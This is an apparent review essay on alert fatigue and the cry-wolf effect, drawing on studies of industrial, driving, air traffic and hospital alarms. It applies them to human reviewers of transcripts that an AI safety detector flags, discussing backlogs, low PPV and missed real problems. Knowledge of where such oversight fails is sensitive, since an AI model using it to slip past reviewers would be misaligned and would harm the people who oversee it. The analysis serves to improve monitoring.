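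When 10% of alerts are true (a PPV of 10%), ignoring one carries the same risk of error as acting on one without checking when 90% are true. In Experiments 2 and 3, people readily acted without checking at the high PPV but avoided ignoring alerts at the low one, although the points at stake were the same. They may have thought a miss was worse because the setting was a chemical plant, or they may have found it easier to excuse a mistake made by following the detector. They dismissed alerts when they couldn't check them or had too much else to do, but were not generally inclined to dismiss them.

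### Compliance, reliance and the two kinds of error

In theory, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance (acting on alerts), and misses should mainly reduce reliance (taking no action when there is no alert). *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007) presents this account and reports that the data tend to support it.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested 32 students to see how false alarms and misses change responses to alerts. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In half of the trials the gauge went out of its safe range, and the student had to press a key. Three of the four groups had an aid that sounded an alert. One aid made no errors, one erred only by giving false alarms, and one erred only by missing events. The two faulty aids were each right in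 60% of trials, and the researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Results of the aid in 80 trials | Response time to a true alert | Students' sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.91 s (same failures, no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 true alerts, 40 correct silences | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| False alarms only | 40 true alerts, 32 false alarms, 8 correct silences | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
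| Misses only | 8 true alerts, 32 misses, 40 correct silences | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid missed 80% of failures responded to its rare alerts as fast as students with a perfect aid. False alarms made students about four times slower to respond to true alerts, and slower than students who had no aid.

But the students whose aid gave false alarms still reported 93% of the failures it caught, so the cry-wolf effect was mostly delay, probably because they reread the gauge before answering. Their low sensitivity came mainly from wrongly agreeing with 35% of the false alarms. A detector with many false alarms can therefore make people slow to respond and also too willing to believe its alerts.

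False alarms also reduced reliance. Before any alert had sounded, students whose aid gave false alarms did worse at the joystick task than students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching the gauge. They apparently had no reason to, because their aid never missed a failure and they knew that its only errors were false alarms. This is better evidence of excessive discounting than anything in the chemical plant experiments, though it concerns the detector's silence rather than its alerts.

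Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. False alarms are conspicuous and annoying, so people may come to see the aid as generally bad without distinguishing between its types of error. The alerts may also have interrupted the joystick task more often. Or students may have been glancing at the gauge to be ready to judge the next alert. If so, they still trusted the aid when it was silent, and their worse joystick performance was another result of not trusting the alerts.

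Each faulty aid in that experiment made only one kind of error. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* describes a 2012 experiment by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler with aids that made both. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each image. For some students, red cues were right 90% of the time and green cues either 75% or 95%. Their compliance with red cues was about the same at either green accuracy. For the rest, green cues were right 90% of the time and red cues either 75% or 95%. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, reliance on green cues disappeared.

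The students saw a cue before every image and learned after each answer whether they had been right, so false alarms were no easier to notice than misses. That counts against the idea that people react more to false alarms only because they notice them more. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any loss of trust makes them reluctant to accept an "all clear" without checking.

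Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that false alarms reduce reliance. In their Experiment 1, everyone trusted the green light when it was right at least 86% of the time, even if 90% of the red lights were false. But their design may have hidden an effect, because they raised the share of false red lights by making faulty containers rarer, which also made the green light more accurate. When people could check, the share of green lights they checked rose from about zero to about 40% as the green light's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. With the additional task in Experiment 4, it rose only to about 9%.

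False alarms reliably weaken or delay compliance and sometimes weaken reliance too, while misses weaken reliance and leave compliance mostly intact. However, Manzey and colleagues cite some work, including a 2009 paper by Rice, in which the effects were less selective. A team that raises its detector's threshold will have fewer false alarms and more misses, and on this evidence its reviewers should answer the remaining alerts more readily. But Dixon's students caught about 95% of the failures that their aid missed, because they could see the gauge themselves. Reviewers who see only flagged transcripts would catch none of the misses, so raising the threshold is less attractive than the improvement in compliance alone would make it.

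### False alarms behind the wheel

Laboratory participants may see dozens of false alarms in an hour, but driving studies have tested whether one or two are enough to change behaviour. In the simulator study by Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz, 110 people drove on a busy motorway, and a police car or ambulance came up behind them up to three times. Some drivers received an in-car warning 15 seconds before the emergency vehicle would overtake, and when the warning was false, no vehicle came.

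The third warning was always true. Drivers who had received only true warnings took 14.2 seconds to move over after the vehicle came into view, while drivers with at least one earlier false alarm took 18.3 seconds. Those with one false alarm averaged 17.6 seconds and those with two averaged 19.8. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067), but it was in the expected direction and the comparison involved only about 40 drivers across four groups, so the result does not show that a second false alarm has no further effect.

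At the second warning, drivers whose first warning had been false moved over almost as quickly as drivers whose first had been true (17.9 and 17.1 seconds). This is puzzling because, if one false alarm does harm, the harm should have shown up there as well.

*Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, gave 80 drivers two true warnings and one false one. Half received the false warning first and half received it second. Drivers whose first warning was true delayed the emergency vehicle by 1.6 seconds at that warning, while drivers who had already received a false warning delayed it by 8.5 seconds at their first true one. By the last warning, the two groups' delays were similar, at 3.6 and 4.0 seconds.

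This is roughly how drivers would respond if they updated sensibly on their experience. A driver whose only warning was false has seen no true warnings, so it is reasonable for them to lose a lot of confidence in the system. Drivers who received one true and one false warning have seen the same proportion of true warnings whichever came first, and the two groups behaved alike. Weibull and colleagues conclude that the proportion of false alarms matters more than their order. They cite two earlier studies of collision warnings in which drivers changed their behaviour only when most of the warnings were false.

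A much smaller share of false alarms may be enough to make a warning useless. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) measured how quickly people noticed a hazard, such as a car pulling out, in short dashcam videos. In their first experiment, with 46 drivers, every video contained a hazard and three beeps warned of it 80% of the time, so the only errors were misses and bad timing. The beeps helped even when they came a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared, and the earliest ones saved about 400 milliseconds.

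In the second experiment, with 48 different drivers, only half of the videos contained a hazard. 20% of the beeps were false for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group noticed hazards any faster with a true warning than with no warning, and a statistical comparison favoured "no benefit" by more than ten to one. Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate only a certain number of false alarms in a session, since their participants heard at least 20, while simulator studies with better results had eight or fewer.

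The experiments differed in more than false alarms. People in the first knew that a hazard was coming and only had to report which side it was on, while people in the second had to decide whether there was one. They were also about 93% accurate at locating hazards, which left little for a warning to improve. The experiments show that a warning can be right 80% of the time and still not help an attentive person who can see the road, but they don't show that the drivers had learned to distrust it.

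Drivers may also forgive an alarm if they can see why it sounded. Song and Wolfe cite several studies that distinguish false alarms, which have no apparent cause, from unnecessary ones, such as a warning about a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement. Unnecessary alarms reduce compliance less than false ones do. The detector may have made the same error in both cases, so the difference comes partly from whether the driver understands the error.

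### Air traffic controllers and the missing cry-wolf effect

The best-known field study found no cry-wolf effect. Controllers who guide aircraft between airports have a system that raises a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of these alerts were unhelpful (nuisance alerts). The estimate was based partly on whether controllers responded, so it can't show whether they were right not to respond to the others.

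Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records to judge whether each alert was true or false, independently of how the controller responded. Of 497 alerts at five facilities, 47% were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or react to them later, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often. The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), reports 495 alerts, 45% of them false, with a range of 28% to 58%. Facilities with more false alerts did have more alerts that drew no response, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true.

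This is because the controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They already had the traffic in mind and could check an alert with a glance, so in the terms of the chemical plant experiments, checking took almost no effort. The PPV was also not very low, at somewhere between 42% and 72%, and even students checked most alerts in that range when they had time. The field result and the laboratory results therefore agree better than they first appear to.

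The study is a weaker test of how controllers respond to alerts that surprise them. In the journal version, when the paths of two aircraft were hard to visualise, controllers relied on the system more but complied with it less. They were more willing to treat silence as a sign of safety and less willing to act on an alert. This is a concern because alerts had the most to add in those cases. The facilities compared also all had many false alerts, so the study can't show how controllers would behave with hardly any.

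*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) argues that air traffic controllers might still start ignoring alerts if false conflict alerts were frequent and sounded the same as other alarms. This is plausible, but it describes a hypothetical case rather than measured behavior.

### Where discounting is likely

Of the conditions these studies varied, being able to check alerts made the most difference. With the same detector and the same share of false alerts, people who couldn't check ignored most alerts, while people who could check investigated almost all of them. A heavier workload led people who could check to ignore more alerts, but only when nine in ten alerts were false. Experience also matters, since one false alarm considerably slowed the responses of drivers new to the system, and one true alarm was enough to eliminate this delay.

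Like the controllers, a reviewer of AI transcripts can check the evidence behind an alert. But a five-minute check takes much longer than a glance at a radar screen or eight seconds with a heat image, and the reviewer has no independent view of events before the flag arrives. The reviewer is therefore closer to the overworked participants in Experiment 4. The lowest PPV in any of these experiments was 10%, ten times that of the transcript detector in the earlier example. People may ignore even more alerts at 1%, but nobody in these studies worked with a PPV that low.

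The experiments are less clear about whether the discounting is excessive. Many participants who ignored alerts were following their incentives, and a slow response may only mean that someone is checking the alert first. A falling response rate therefore does not by itself show that an operations team is discounting its alerts too much.

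## How alert volume, repetition and rare events dull responses

People who stop responding to alerts haven't always lost trust in the detector. Hospital staff use the term "alert fatigue" for almost any weak response, whatever its cause. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety agency, describes busy workers who become desensitised to safety alerts because there are so many and most don't matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review of medication safety, treats alert fatigue as "a unified construct" with high override rates as its outward sign. (To override an alert is to dismiss it and carry on.)

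The label covers at least four processes. Any of them can leave a true alert unanswered, but they have different causes.

| Process | Mechanism | Observation that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Earlier alerts were false, so the reviewer expects the next one to be false | Responses weaken as the false-alert share rises, even if the number of alerts stays the same |
| Habituation | A familiar alert draws less attention each time it appears | Responses weaken with repetition even if the alerts are true, and recover when the alert looks or sounds different |
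| Overload | Alerts arrive faster than people can review them | Alerts go unopened on busy days but not on quiet ones |
| Rare-target effect | People who seldom find a problem stop searching sooner or demand more evidence | Reviewers examine a case and still miss the problem, even if no detector is involved |

Learned distrust causes the cry-wolf effect, but people can also pick up distrust from others. PSNet describes a teenager in hospital who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, partly because colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". People can also distrust alerts without feeling fatigued by them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, one participant said the alerts in their record system were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved".

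### Reminders that keep coming back

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared overload and habituation, which they call desensitisation, as explanations for alert fatigue. They studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug allergies and interactions. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

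Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (for example, 14% instead of 20%). Acceptance was also 10% lower for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

If habituation were the main cause, clinicians should have accepted a new reminder often at first and less often as it became familiar. Only one of the six reminders that the network launched during the study followed this pattern. It recommended flu vaccination for patients over 65, and patients who came in late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere, which would also explain the decline. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised study by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for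 a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

Acceptance of alerts doesn't always decline over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of the warnings each year from 2020 to 2024. But even the busiest year had only about 600 warnings, so most clinicians probably saw too few to get used to them.

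Habituation may explain the lower acceptance of repeats in Ancker's data, but so may other factors. Clinicians can have the same good reason to dismiss a reminder twice, such as a patient who refused a vaccine in March and is due for the same reminder in May. When clinicians had dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Low acceptance could also cause the repeats. If dismissed reminders return at the next visit and accepted ones disappear, clinicians who accept few reminders will receive more repeats.

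The evidence on overload is also mixed. Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was not linked to how many patients or visits they had in a year, but a yearly total is a poor measure of whether someone was rushed when a particular reminder appeared, and Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more of the reminders, the opposite of what a simple overload theory predicts. Differences between their patients may explain this.

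### Slow answers to bedside alarms

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They measured how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, when a monitor sounded and no clinician was with the patient. They compared these times with how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had been non-actionable, meaning they called for no treatment or consultation.

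| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 75% answered within | General ward: half answered within | General ward: 75% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response was ten times slower after 80 or more such alarms than after fewer than 30. On the general ward the median barely changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The top category contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, so these figures are rough.

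Distrust, habituation and overload would all produce this pattern. A nurse who has answered 80 needless alarms from one child's monitor has good reason to expect the next one to be needless too. The alarms also reached the nurse's phone as near-identical messages, with a room number and the word "monitor", and this kind of repetition leads to habituation. A nurse busy with another child will be slow to respond whatever they think of the monitor. Bonafide and colleagues studied too few nurses to adjust for workload.

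They published a larger follow-up in 2017. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), response times depended on the number of patients per nurse, how long the nurse had been working, the severity of the child's condition, and physical and mental fatigue. At least some of the delay was therefore probably unrelated to the monitor's record. PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that the average response took more than ten minutes and that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable.

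An alarm can be accurate and still require no action. In the 2015 study's intensive care unit, about 76% of alarms correctly reported the child's condition, but only 13% called for action. If better sensors had eliminated every incorrect reading, the actionable share would have risen only to 17% there, and from 1% to less than 3% on the ward. Most of the improvement would have to come from changing the criteria for sounding an alarm.

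Large numbers of alarms don't always slow people down much. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. The two busier departments averaged one every 30 seconds. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132 seconds. By the study's estimates, doubling the busier departments' rate by adding 120 alarms an hour would add about one second to the time for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to severe alarms by letting minor ones wait. But confirming an alarm may only mean pressing a button, so these times don't show how soon anyone examined the patient.

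### What an override rate can tell us

Studies of drug alerts usually report how often clinicians override them. The 2025 review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* puts the override rate for drug-interaction alerts at 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. Ancker and colleagues give the same range for drug alerts and trace it to a 2006 paper, so it is older than the review suggests. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) also cites rates above 90%, and warns that clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and dismiss true ones as well.

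An override is a mistake only if the alert was right and the clinician should have acted on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, or about 60%. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss it with the patient. The system recorded these responses as overrides even though the clinicians had said they would follow up.

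Some alerts should be overridden every time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one meant for hospital admissions that also fired when a doctor from an outpatient clinic opened the patient's record. In the painkiller study, clinicians accepted 40% of warnings about patients who had taken such drugs before, and about 96% of the other warnings. They may have reasoned, perhaps correctly, that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again.

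A low override rate doesn't prove trust either, because it can depend on whether the system lets people override its alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that ranked its alerts by level. The system stopped 97% of the prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. The levels also covered different kinds of problem, so severity may explain part of the difference.

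Override rates can fall without anyone changing how they respond to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. They will then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

To judge whether an override was appropriate, someone must decide independently whether the alert was right. Miller and colleagues, whom Ancker also cites, had experts review overrides of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin. The only factor they found to be associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of harm from alert volume than any overall override rate, and it suggests overload or distraction at that moment.

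### Missing what is rare

Reviewers can also miss a problem in a case they have opened and read. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. No detector was involved, so distrust of one can't explain the increase in misses.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies found bigger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished and that the true effect is smaller than the average reported.

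Some of this shift is reasonable, because the same suspicious sign is more likely to be harmless when real problems are rarer. The shift becomes a mistake when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening and the review of dangerous AI behaviour.

People may also search less. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with known answers, at least half of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. They also searched longer before deciding that a display had no T (2.99 seconds, up from 2.76). Overload can't explain this result, because the students did better when they had more displays to search.

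In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) looked for the same effect in email security. Participants did a simulated clerical job that involved 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. The 1% rate meant only three attacks, so the experiment gives a very crude measure of any one person's ability.

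A filter that stops more attacks makes people more likely to miss the ones that get through, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox." The filter can still be well worth having. Suppose it cuts the number of attacks reaching an employee from 60 to 3. If the employee used to miss a tenth of the attacks, six succeeded. Even if they now miss every attack, only three will succeed.

Someone working through a queue of alerts encounters real problems at a rate equal to the PPV. In the earlier transcript detector example, that rate is about 1%, as low as in Sawyer and Hancock's rarest condition. A low PPV can therefore make reviewers distrust the alerts and also overlook problems in the transcripts they do read. To separate these two effects, a team could give the same transcripts to other reviewers and present them as a random audit sample. If those reviewers missed just as many problems,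 the detector's reputation would not be the cause.

### Tired people and steady responses

Alert fatigue also differs from ordinary tiredness. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept 36 military personnel awake for about 24 hours. The participants searched sonar images of the sea floor for rare targets while an automatic system circled possible ones. Its false alarm and miss rates stayed the same throughout.

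The participants found 79% of the main targets when they were rested and 78% at the end. They rejected 22% of the system's correct cues at first and 19% at the end. Yet their average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, so people's stated trust can drop without changing how they respond to alerts.

Sleep loss may not have caused the drop, because the participants had also seen more of the system's errors by then. The study also doesn't show that the cues protected tired people from mistakes, because nobody worked without them while sleep-deprived. Smith and colleagues think performance more likely held up because of training and practice.

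### When the queue is longer than the day

A team can miss alerts because it lacks time to review them, even if it fully trusts the detector. Suppose a team receives 500 alerts a day and needs six minutes to review each one, for a total of 50 reviewer-hours. If it has only 24 reviewer-hours available each day, it can review 240 alerts, and the other 260 will go unread.

If the team carries unread alerts over, the backlog will reach 1,300 after five days, which is more than five days' work even if no new alerts arrive. Reviewers who start with the oldest will soon be reading about events from last week. They could instead open all 500 alerts each day and spend just under three minutes on each. The log would then show no unread alerts, but reviewers would miss problems that take six minutes to find, and those misses would look like carelessness or distrust of the alerts.

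Whether a more accurate detector helps depends on which errors it reduces. Suppose 5 of the 500 alerts are true. Halving the false alarms would leave about 253 alerts, and the team could read all but 13. If the detector instead caught twice as many real problems with the same number of false alarms, the queue would grow to 505.

Adding 26 reviewer-hours a day would clear the queue, but 99% of the alerts would still be false. Reviewers who had learned to expect false alarms would have no reason to stop, and because they would still rarely find a real problem, they would probably keep missing some. Changing an alert's colour or sound might counter habituation, but it would not make the alerts more accurate.

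Removing low-value alerts can ease all four processes, which may be why people have used a single label for them. The 2025 review of drug alerts describes an academic medical centre that averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted more of those that remained. That result can't show which process had affected clinicians' responses, and fewer alerts can also mean more misses. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of patient monitoring, found that some staff had disabled alarms altogether.

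A team that has missed a true alert should therefore find out whether anyone opened it. If it sat unread because there were more alerts that day than reviewers could get through, more reviewer time could have helped. If a reviewer read the case for six minutes and closed it, the team needs to know why the reviewer thought it was harmless.

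## What accuracy feedback changes

Reviewers who close an alert seldom learn whether they were right to close it. Accuracy feedback is information on whether an alert, or the reviewer's decision about it, was correct. It could stop reviewers from discounting good alerts, but it could also lead them to discount alerts more.

| Feedback | Example in a review queue | What the reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
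| On each decision | "You closed this alert, but the transcript was harmful" | How accurate the reviewer and the detector are |
| On each alert | An investigator labels every alert true or false | How often alerts are true |
| Summary figure | "Last month, 5% of alerts were true" | The average PPV, but not which alerts to believe |
| Late or missing outcome | A customer reports damage three months later, or nobody does | Little, unless someone links the outcome to the alert |

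In a yes-or-no task, feedback on decisions and feedback on alerts give the same information. Someone who closes an alert and learns that closing it was wrong can work out that the alert was true. At work, the two kinds of feedback can differ, because a supervisor may approve of escalating an ambiguous transcript even if it turns out to be harmless.

Wiczorek and Meyer note that alarm researchers have used both, and have sometimes let people check the evidence or watch how the situation developed. Only a few studies gave a summary at the end, which is what many workplaces provide. Nobody had systematically tested whether feedback helps people use alarms better.

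### Two detectors, with and without feedback

Their 2019 experiment was such a test. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors and judged from the length of bars in a picture whether a product was faulty. Half of the products were faulty. Students gained ten points for a correct decision and lost ten for a wrong one, and each point was a ticket in a cash lottery. One second after each picture appeared, a detector showed a red cue ("Sort out") or a green one ("Pass").

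The experiment had a two-by-two design with 20 students in each group. Half of the students had a detector whose red and green cues were both right 90% of the time (PPV 0.9, d' 2.6). For the other half, the cues were right 70% of the time (PPV 0.7, d' 1.05). Half of the students with each detector learned after every decision whether they had been right.

All the students first made 60 practice decisions and 60 scored ones without a detector, then 80 practice decisions and 200 scored ones with one. Everyone received feedback during practice, so the groups differed only in the scored rounds. Unaided, the students had a d' of about 1.8, between those of the two detectors.

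| 200 aided decisions | Better detector, feedback | Better detector, no feedback | Worse detector, feedback | Worse detector, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint d' of student and detector | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Compliance (shift after a red cue) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reliance (shift after a green cue) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Trust in the detector (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
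| Confidence in decisions (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Without feedback, students with the better detector did not do significantly better than students working alone. Feedback raised their joint d' from 2.0 to 2.5, although they would still have done slightly better by obeying every cue. With the worse detector, feedback did not change performance, which stayed below that of students working alone.

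Meyer and Kuchar's measure of warranted trust shows how much of the discounting feedback removed. When half of the products are faulty and both cues are equally accurate, the best gap between a person's cut-offs after red and green is

gap = 2 × ln[PPV / (1 − PPV)] / the person's d'

For the better detector, this gives a best gap of 2 × ln(9) / 1.8, or about 2.4 standard deviations. The gap students actually used, which is the sum of their compliance and reliance, was 1.4 without feedback (57% of the best value) and 2.3 with feedback (94%). These rough figures suggest that feedback removed nearly all of the discounting.

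Wiczorek and Meyer think students should have ignored the worse detector, but even a weak detector adds some information if its errors are unrelated to how the bars look. The same calculation puts the best gap for this detector at about 0.9. Students used a gap of 0.7 without feedback and 1.1 with it, so on average they gave the cues roughly the right weight. However, they reached a d' of only 1.6, while an ideal observer would have reached about 2.0. Perhaps some students relied on the cues too much and others too little, or perhaps they examined the bars less carefully once a cue was there.

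### Better use without more trust

Feedback did not change students' trust ratings for either detector, although the paper's abstract reports an increase. Students had already seen 80 cues with the right answers during practice, and at that point they rated the better detector 3.4 and the worse one 2.5. Another 200 answers mostly confirmed what they already knew about the detector.

The students could still learn what happened when they overruled the detector. A student may think the detector is fairly good and believe they can spot its mistakes. If they find that most of their corrections are wrong, they have a reason to stop correcting it, even if they don't think any better of it. Wiczorek and Meyer similarly suggest that people treat the detector as a teammate and feel they ought to contribute even when they would do better to defer. A single five-point question may also have been too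 crude to detect a small rise in trust.

Later experiments also found that trust and use can diverge. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) studied an aid whose accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. People depended on the aid more when it was more accurate, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ.

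Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, made similar changes to an aid's accuracy and showed 80 people the right answer after each of 300 judgements. Participants' trust ratings stayed flat as the aid improved or deteriorated, though those who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout. Participants' performance rose and fell with the aid's accuracy, but this shows only that they kept using it, since someone who follows a fixed share of the advice will do better whenever the advice is better.

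A survey of reviewers' trust is therefore a poor test of whether feedback has worked, since it would have shown none of the improvement in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment.

### Announcing reliability or letting people learn it

Telling reviewers how accurate a detector is would take less work than giving them feedback on every case. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021) with 70 people who searched sonar images for naval mines. An aid marked possible mines and was right on 83% of images, but the researchers varied its mix of errors. It either gave false alarms on 12% of mine-free images and missed 22% of mines, or gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. The researchers told half of the participants the false-alarm rate in advance and gave nobody feedback during the scored rounds.

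The informed group trusted the aid more. Their criterion for reporting a mine also stayed about the same at both settings, while uninformed people became more willing to report one when the aid raised more alarms. But informed people were no better at telling mines from harmless objects.

The announcement was misleading. People were told to expect a false alarm on 24% (or 12%) of "the trials", but half of the images contained a mine and so couldn't produce a false alarm. The real share was 12% (or 6%). Doubling the false-alarm rate also sounds worse than it was, because the share of alarms that were correct (the PPV) fell only from 87% to 79%. Announcing the PPV would have avoided both problems.

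*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that people detecting deception trusted a machine more when they saw any accuracy figure, even 50%. Explaining the figure as a frequency removed most of this effect. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites an experiment in which a high stated accuracy raised trust, but by less once people had seen the system perform worse than stated.

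People who learn from experience have a different problem in that they react strongly to the latest outcome. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated adviser's help. After each case, students saw the correct answer and estimated the chance the adviser would be right next time. Their estimates moved towards the adviser's true accuracy but lagged behind it.

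Few students learned by simple counting, as in the formula for the estimated PPV given earlier. The model that fitted best overall has two running estimates, each of which changes after every case:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong. One estimate has a small α and changes slowly, while the other has a large α and changes fast. People normally use the slow estimate and switch to the fast one after a big enough surprise.

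When the adviser was right 75% of the time throughout, α, the weight given to the latest outcome, averaged 0.01 for the slow estimate and 0.44 for the fast one. Starting from 75%, one error would lower the slow estimate to 74% and the fast one to 42%. Someone who had counted 30 correct answers in 40 cases should lower their estimate only to 73% after one more error. The fast estimate's drop is excessive unless the adviser has just broken down, in which case it is useful.

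Neither method is enough by itself. An announced accuracy figure isn't distorted by the most recent case, but people may misread it, and it can't show them how good their own corrections are. Participants in Manzey's chemical plant experiments had both, and many chose the best policy for their payoffs.

### Feedback on advice from AI

Most research on AI advice has left out feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together. Only ten included feedback on outcomes, and none varied it experimentally. Without feedback, people working with AI tended to do slightly worse than whichever did better alone, and with feedback they tended to do slightly better. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero, and the studies that gave feedback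 may have differed from the others in other ways.

Two projects that varied feedback found large effects on behaviour. In the third experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 students answered 30 reasoning questions and then received a language model's advice on five of them. The advice on the first four was either all right or all wrong. On the fifth, the model always argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of. The table shows how many students switched to the model's answer on that last question.

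| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | One-line hint, feedback | One-line hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Students who got feedback followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record, but the adviser's record made no significant difference when students got no feedback. Feedback also mattered when the advice was a one-line hint, which is closer to an alert than a conversation is.

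Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and falls when people see errors. Their first two experiments fit this account, but in the third, students followed the always-right adviser more often with feedback than without it, so feedback can also build reliance. (It did these students no good, because the adviser was wrong on the last question.)

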